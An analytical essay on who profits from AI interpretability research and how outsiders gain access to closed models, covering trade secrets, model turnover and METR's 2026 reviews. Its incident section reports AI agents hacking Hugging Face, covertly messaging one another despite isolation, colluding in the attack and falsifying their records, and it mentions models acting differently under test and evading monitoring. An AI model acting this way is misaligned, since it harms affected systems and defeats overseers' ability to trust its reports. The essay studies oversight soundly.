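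Of all the uses described here, this technique gives its inventor the least control over who benefits, because rivals can use it without a Jacobian lens. Any developer that can train its own model can interrupt it, ask for a reflection and train on the answer. Anthropic did the difficult part, finding a reason to try this, and then gave the idea away by publishing it. The technique's commercial value depends on whether it improves behaviour more, or more cheaply, than training a model directly on good conduct.

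### Selling explanations

Amodei expected the commercial advantage to come mainly from customers who need explanations. The essay's example is mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant has to give specific reasons, at least if the applicant asks for them.

If explanations of this kind worked, the developer of a closed-weight model could keep nearly all the profit from them. Any company can offer to explain an open-weight model's decisions, so competition would keep the price down, but only Anthropic and partners with access to Claude's internals could explain Claude's decisions by examining its activations.

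But Amodei named no customers and gave no revenue figure, and the evidence on current tools isn't encouraging. A lender has to give the reasons that determined its decision. Natural language autoencoders often get details wrong, and when Karvonen and colleagues tested them, their explanations almost never identified what had caused the model's behaviour. Giving a false reason could get a bank into more trouble than not using AI. The bank could also use a simple scoring formula, which is less capable than a language model but easy to explain, so interpretability would have to make the language model explainable enough to be worth using instead.

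### Can a separate company profit?

Goodfire is a test of whether a company can sell this knowledge without a leading model of its own. Its product, Silico, has versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, records that the company raised $50 million in April 2025 and was worth $1.25 billion by February 2026. In November, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion.

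That price would be four times the February valuation and at least 50 times the world's annual spending on interpretability research, if Longterm Wiki's rough estimate of $50 to $100 million is right. OpenAI's interest grew out of its attempts that summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The price suggests that a large developer may value the ability to investigate its models very highly. But OpenAI had only considered a purchase, and a valuation reflects the earnings investors expect, which may differ greatly from current revenue.

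Goodfire's position resembles the one Teece warned about. Its reward hacking study used Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI or Anthropic can read the study and train similar probes on their own models for little more than the cost of staff time. Goodfire can earn money from a closed developer only if its staff do the work better than the developer's own, or if the developer buys Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Goodfire as one of four organisations that will assess OpenAI's models from inside the company, so for now it can work with a closed developer without belonging to one.

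Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors, so it would presumably have received some of the price if OpenAI had bought the start-up. A developer can recover some of the value its research creates for other companies by owning part of them, a possibility that the simple version of Arrow's argument omits.

### How long does the return last?

A developer that has fitted a tool to one model must check it, and often refit it, for the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built separate natural language autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and by the start of December it had published a system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

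Suppose a monitor is worth 1 a month while it is running. Fitting it to each new model costs the developer 2 and takes the first month after release. Devising the method was a one-time cost of 10. If the developer releases *n* models and uses each for *T* months, its net gain is *n*[(*T* − 1) − 2] − 10. The table applies this formula to a two-year period.

| Time before the model is replaced | Models in two years | Gain to a rival that copied the method free | Gain to the developer that devised it |
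|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 6 months | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 months | 8 | 0 | −10 |

Faster replacement reduces both companies' gains by the same amount, but only the inventor ends up with a loss, because it also has to recover the 10 it spent on research. The developer can gain more by fitting the monitor before release. With no delay, each three-month model brings a gain of 1, for a total of 8 over two years, which still doesn't cover the 10 spent on the method.

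Because each model is in use for only a short time, developers therefore have reason to favour tools that take little data and compute to refit. A probe needs a few hundred labelled examples, and a Jacobian lens for a medium-sized model takes a few hours, but a natural language autoencoder requires training two copies of the whole model. Self-assessment needs no fitting, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to improve as models do. Developers can also reuse some tools on a new version built on the same base model.

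A reading can stay useful after the company has retired the model. It may explain an old incident or serve as a baseline for the next model. It may also turn out to hold for other models, which makes it a general finding that rivals can use too.

### What developers publish and what they withhold

Anthropic has published many of its methods, often with code, and examples of what they reveal in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues show the lens's output for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six prompts, including a picture of a face, a piece of code with a bug and a raw protein sequence. Readers can also explore the full output for a few prepared prompts. In one, Claude counts to five while "halfway" and "done" appear in the lens's output.

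But readers can't choose their own prompts for Claude, so they can't tell whether these readings are typical. Anthropic also has not released its natural language autoencoders for Claude. Outside reviewers do receive some of the evidence withheld from the public.

A developer may keep a tool secret to protect the model or its users, even if the knowledge inside the tool has little commercial value. Fitted tools are useless without the model's activations, but they can still reveal information about the model. A natural language autoencoder for Claude consists of two altered copies of Claude, so releasing it would give away something very close to the model's weights. A set of Jacobian lenses is less sensitive, though it would still reveal how many layers the model has and how many numbers each layer's activations contain. Publishing a description of a misuse monitor might help people get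 around it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A finding about one model would lose much of its value in six months, since a successor may soon replace that model, but a good method would still have most of its useful life left.

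The policy hasn't stopped the company's interpretability team from publishing. Since then, the team has described its probes for Gemini and released a long account of its mistakes. Managers may not consider this work strategic, or they may have held back other results.

### Trade secrets and staff who leave

Trade-secret law gives companies some protection for what they don't publish. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that has economic value because it isn't generally known, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who steals the information or breaks a promise of confidentiality. But the Act expressly allows others to work out the information independently or by reverse engineering. European Union law also allows independent discovery.

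Suppose Anthropic finds that Claude represents "this is a test" along a single direction and keeps the finding secret. If Google's researchers independently find the same thing in Gemini, Anthropic has no claim against them, even if it can prove that it was first.

The law is therefore least useful for general findings. It protects readings of Claude's internals much better, but Anthropic needs it less there because it already controls access to the weights. Methods fall in between, since a rival may invent the same method but might take years to do so.

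People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Amodei recounts that Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, worked on interpretability at Google and then OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic before moving to Google DeepMind. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the outside team that published on sparse autoencoders just before Anthropic did in 2023, later joined Anthropic. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that during the Goodfire talks, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher.

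California, where several of these companies are based, generally doesn't let employers bar staff from joining a competitor. People who leave can't take confidential files or disclose specific secrets, but they can use their skill and general experience. In a young field, much of that experience is knowing what doesn't work.

Google DeepMind's team published a lot of this knowledge. In their post, Nanda and colleagues write that they spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made slower progress than they could have. They had mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations with few active features, without knowing how accurate it had to be. They had also predicted that probes built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which was largely false. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for finding things the researchers hadn't thought to look for.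 A rival that read the post could avoid repeating that work, so a company that cared only about its lead would have had good reason not to publish it.

### Has research become more model-specific?

The worked example in the first section predicts that developers will favour work on their own models over general research. Two leading interpretability teams have recently changed direction in ways that seem to fit this prediction.

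The first was Google DeepMind's, in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues announced that over the past year they had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure their progress on specific tasks, such as stopping a model from behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested.

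Their reasons concern safety and what is achievable. Complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already proved useful. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes their view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length. They don't claim that the more ambitious research is useless or that others should stop doing it.

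Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that text may become a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites the growing number of incidents to investigate. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well.

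These changes don't by themselves confirm the economic account, because applied work isn't necessarily model-specific. Google's improved probe design is a practical tool, but it is also a general method that any developer can use. A complete map of one model's circuits would be extremely model-specific, and both teams have moved away from something close to that. In the terms of the worked example, they may have replaced some unusually expensive readings with cheap methods.

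Timing is another problem, because both companies already had closed models and competitors when they were investing heavily in the more ambitious research. If those incentives alone decided what they studied, they should have chosen applied work from the start. Perhaps competition has become more intense, or perhaps they learned that the ambitious approach was harder than they had hoped. They give the second explanation, and the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders support it.

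These two cases are not independent, because the teams read each other's work and share former colleagues. Google DeepMind's main example of pragmatic interpretability was Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5. The stated reasons may also be incomplete, since researchers who publicly explain a change of direction are unlikely to dwell on commercial pressure. But the same change would make sense for a laboratory with no commercial interests if it believed that dangerous AI would arrive soon, well before anyone completely understood the models.

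Some researchers think the change is a mistake. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that major scientific advances often come from curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict their theories' effects on the world before inventing them. If this is right, the companies' change of direction leaves a gap for universities to fill, much as Nelson's 1959 argument would suggest. That would be true whether profit or safety caused the change.

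A better test would be a general project that a company thinks is feasible and important for safety, but whose results rivals can use immediately. The economic account predicts that companies will tend to turn such projects down. The Jacobian lens is close to such a project, and Anthropic funded and published it. But the project also gave Anthropic new readings of Claude, and the worked example implies that a developer will fund studies that produce both a method and a reading.

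## Can outsiders study a closed model without its weights being released?

A developer can let outsiders study its model while keeping the weights on its own servers, which policy researchers call *structured access*. If this works, a developer that keeps a monopoly on knowledge of its model's internals does so partly by choice.

### The case for access

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager asked what access outside researchers need and proposed that developers build special interfaces for them. Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, concludes from their report that limited access both slows researchers down and changes what they study. Researchers who can't see a model's internals drop the questions that require seeing them.

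Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can see activations and gradients will find failures that others miss. They thought secure interfaces, on-site work and legal agreements could protect the developer. The auditing experiments described earlier only partly support the first claim, since black-box techniques often worked just as well.

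*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) listed activations among the things outside examiners may need, along with older versions of a model, which companies often withdraw. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described existing APIs as too limited for much research and auditing. Its open problems also included how each kind of access affects the risk that someone steals or duplicates the model.

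### How to open a model without giving it away

With a *research interface*, an outsider sends an experiment to the developer's servers and gets back activations or a result. The National Deep Inference Fabric, run from Northeastern University, already lets researchers examine and change the activations of large open-weight models on its computers. A developer could offer the same service for a closed model.

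The main danger is that activations can reveal weights. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a fixed table of weights *W* to produce *y = Wx*. If the interface returns both *x* and *y*, every query gives the user equations for *W*. Suppose one row of *W* has two unknown weights, so *y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*. If one query returns *x* = (1, 0) and *y* = 3, then *w₁* = 3. If another returns *x* = (1, 1) and *y* = 8, then *w₂* = 5. When *x* has *d* numbers, *d* independent examples determine the whole table. For Qwen 3.6 27B, whose layers pass along lists of 5,120 numbers, a few thousand words of text could be enough for one table.

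A developer can reduce this risk by returning activations from only a few widely separated layers, rounding their values, or limiting the number of queries. It can also run only experiments it has approved and return only summaries, such as how often a probe was active. But each restriction makes it harder to explore the model and find something unexpected.

*On-site work* allows more exploration. Visitors use the company's computers, question its staff and ask for more data when something looks odd. The company can watch what they do and refuse requests. It also usually reviews what they publish.

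*Secure computing* is useful when the auditor also has a secret, such as test questions that the developer could otherwise train its model to answer. Both sides send encrypted files to a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read. The enclave proves which program it is running, runs the test and releases only the output that both sides agreed to.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds such systems, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The trial used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions instead of Claude and a secret test. It showed that the procedure works, but not that it is practical for a frontier model. In an earlier project, OpenMined's software let outside researchers study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion by submitting code for the companies to approve and run.

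An enclave could also fit a probe to Claude and report, for example, that the probe was active in 12% of safety tests, without the auditor seeing Claude's internals or Anthropic seeing the probe. Enclaves are much less useful for open-ended research, because both sides have to agree beforehand on which results can be released.

### What outside reviewers saw in 2026

Most of the outside access that companies gave in 2026 went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual guardrails. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the results before publication.

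In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

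According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation of this kind of incident requires the four kinds of access in the table.

| Access METR wants after an incident | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
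| Searches of the training data | None, as the agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

The visits improved METR's evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. METR estimates that the transcripts together cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the main message board.

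The main model was an internal one that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and found no instance of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators relied on what the agents had written, although the agents had been trying to falsify their own records. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained at least a small fake part.

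OpenAI could still find out what the model was representing. Activations depend only on the weights and the text, so anyone with both can run a saved transcript through the model again and get nearly the same activations. If OpenAI still has the encrypted weights, an outside team could do this on the company's premises. Gaps in the transcripts would cause some errors, and current tools may not handle transcripts millions of tokens long.

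For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published with parts removed. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

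After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. To its credit, Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review, but it had already decided which examples the public would see.

From August to October, METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers, but neither asked nor got to try the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

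Brinsa's article gives an example of what the private material added. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but most readers would have imagined a lower number.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. If the team's access includes the tools Anthropic uses to read Claude's activations, METR could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust. OpenAI's plan to have Goodfire assess its models from inside the company may be even more promising, because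 Goodfire specializes in interpretability.

Outside scrutiny can also turn up facts that the developer didn't know. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth case while gathering transcripts for METR, in a set that the search had missed. METR had not yet started reading, and nobody had to look inside a model to find the case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

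### Do any rules require access to internals?

American rules deal mostly with having an auditor and less with what the auditor may examine. In September 2026, several AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one commitment as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. A company could keep a pledge worded that way without letting anyone outside see its model's activations.

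Illinois has gone further and will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But an auditor can use documents and interviews alone to check whether a company followed its safety procedures, so a duty to be audited doesn't necessarily give anyone a right to look inside the model.

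The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring access to model internals. Its safety and security chapter asks companies to give evaluators of their riskiest models adequate access, including to activations and gradients where appropriate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides adequate access into access to the model, information about it and enough time.

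The code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The words "where appropriate" also let a developer argue that an evaluation doesn't need activations. The code concerns evaluators of dangerous models, so it doesn't help a university group that wants to study how Claude plans rhymes.

Governments could also pay for access. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes research agreements between federal agencies, AI companies and interpretability organisations to find and fix weaknesses in AI used for national security. It also recommends that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI. This would give developers a commercial reason to allow outside research, but the results might be classified.

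### Who gets to explain a model?

Moller's main complaint is that the companies that sell AI also produce the most authoritative accounts of how it works. One example is Anthropic's article about emotion concepts in Claude, which has a "Try Claude" button at the top. Moller worries about emphasis, and about a pattern in which a company identifies a hidden danger, shows that only someone with inside access can detect it, and presents itself as the one to trust. Moller doesn't accuse Anthropic of making anything up.

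Outsiders can test a method or a general finding on open-weight models, as Nanda's team did with the Jacobian lens. They can't test an interpretation of Claude's internals this way, so Moller's argument is strongest for that kind of knowledge. The withheld monitoring examples support the argument better than the button does, because they show that a company can give the public too favourable an impression by choosing which evidence to release.

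Developers have three main reasons for limiting access. One is security, because every additional person or computer with access gives thieves another possible route. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but regards both incidents as near misses. The risk of theft is a good reason to have evaluators work on the developer's machines, but a weaker reason to keep them out.

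The second reason is the money and staff time required. METR used roughly $400,000 of free API credits in its six days at OpenAI, and took up the time of researchers who were still investigating the incident. The credits were a small expense for OpenAI, but no company could provide this much support to every academic who asked.

Trade secrets are the hardest of the three to accommodate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is the spillover problem again, and a company that thinks AI development is already too fast also has a safety reason to withhold such details. METR's private report contained over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed METR to quote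 only 30 publicly. METR paraphrased some of the others.

Outsiders can't tell how many of these redactions were necessary, because a company can give the same explanation whether it removed a passage to protect a training method or to avoid embarrassment. METR secured the right to state whether redactions affected its conclusions, and it partly solves this problem by doing so.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be an effective check because it is too small, its staff have close social ties to Anthropic, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

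METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts against the idea that METR is merely friendly to the companies it investigates. The objection that companies can revoke its access is harder to answer. In its report on OpenAI, METR writes that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have had to weigh that risk.

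### What confidentiality keeps private

When Anthropic shows METR something in confidence, a few more people gain the knowledge, but it is still a club good because Anthropic controls who has access. The public gets only METR's verdict, which is different from the underlying knowledge and much more limited.

An invented example shows how much a verdict depends on the reviewer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and a reviewer who never raises a false alarm examines it and finds nothing. If *p* is the original chance of a fault and *d* is the share of faults that the reviewer would detect, the chance that one is still there is

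*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

If a model has a 20% chance of having a fault, a review that finds none lowers that chance to about 5% when the reviewer detects 80% of faults, but only to about 15% when the reviewer detects 30%. Both reviewers publish the same verdict, and readers who can't see the evidence have little basis for estimating the detection rate. This problem arises in practice, since Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

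In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on the OpenAI investigation, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators and form their own views. Cotra says this would also help rival companies, which learn about one another's work mainly from public documents because sharing it privately is legally and socially difficult. Even those documents usually leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

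The interests of the public and the developer conflict most directly over redaction. To protect its lead, Anthropic might redact the details that would let Google reproduce one of Anthropic's safety techniques. Google can learn from a confidential review that the technique works, but it still has to work out how to build it.

Confidential access has one economic advantage over secrecy, because it offers a way around Arrow's paradox, which is that buyers can't judge information before they have it. An evaluator that doesn't compete with the seller can examine the information and vouch for it without passing it on. If METR confirmed that Anthropic's monitoring works, for example, a bank could pay more for Claude, and Anthropic would earn something from the monitoring without revealing how it operates.

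Evaluators could carry what they learn at one company to its rivals. METR has worked inside or alongside several competing companies, and its staff may later join one of them, taking their general experience with them as a developer's own departing staff would. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, which protects their independence from that company but does not prevent them from taking knowledge to its rivals.
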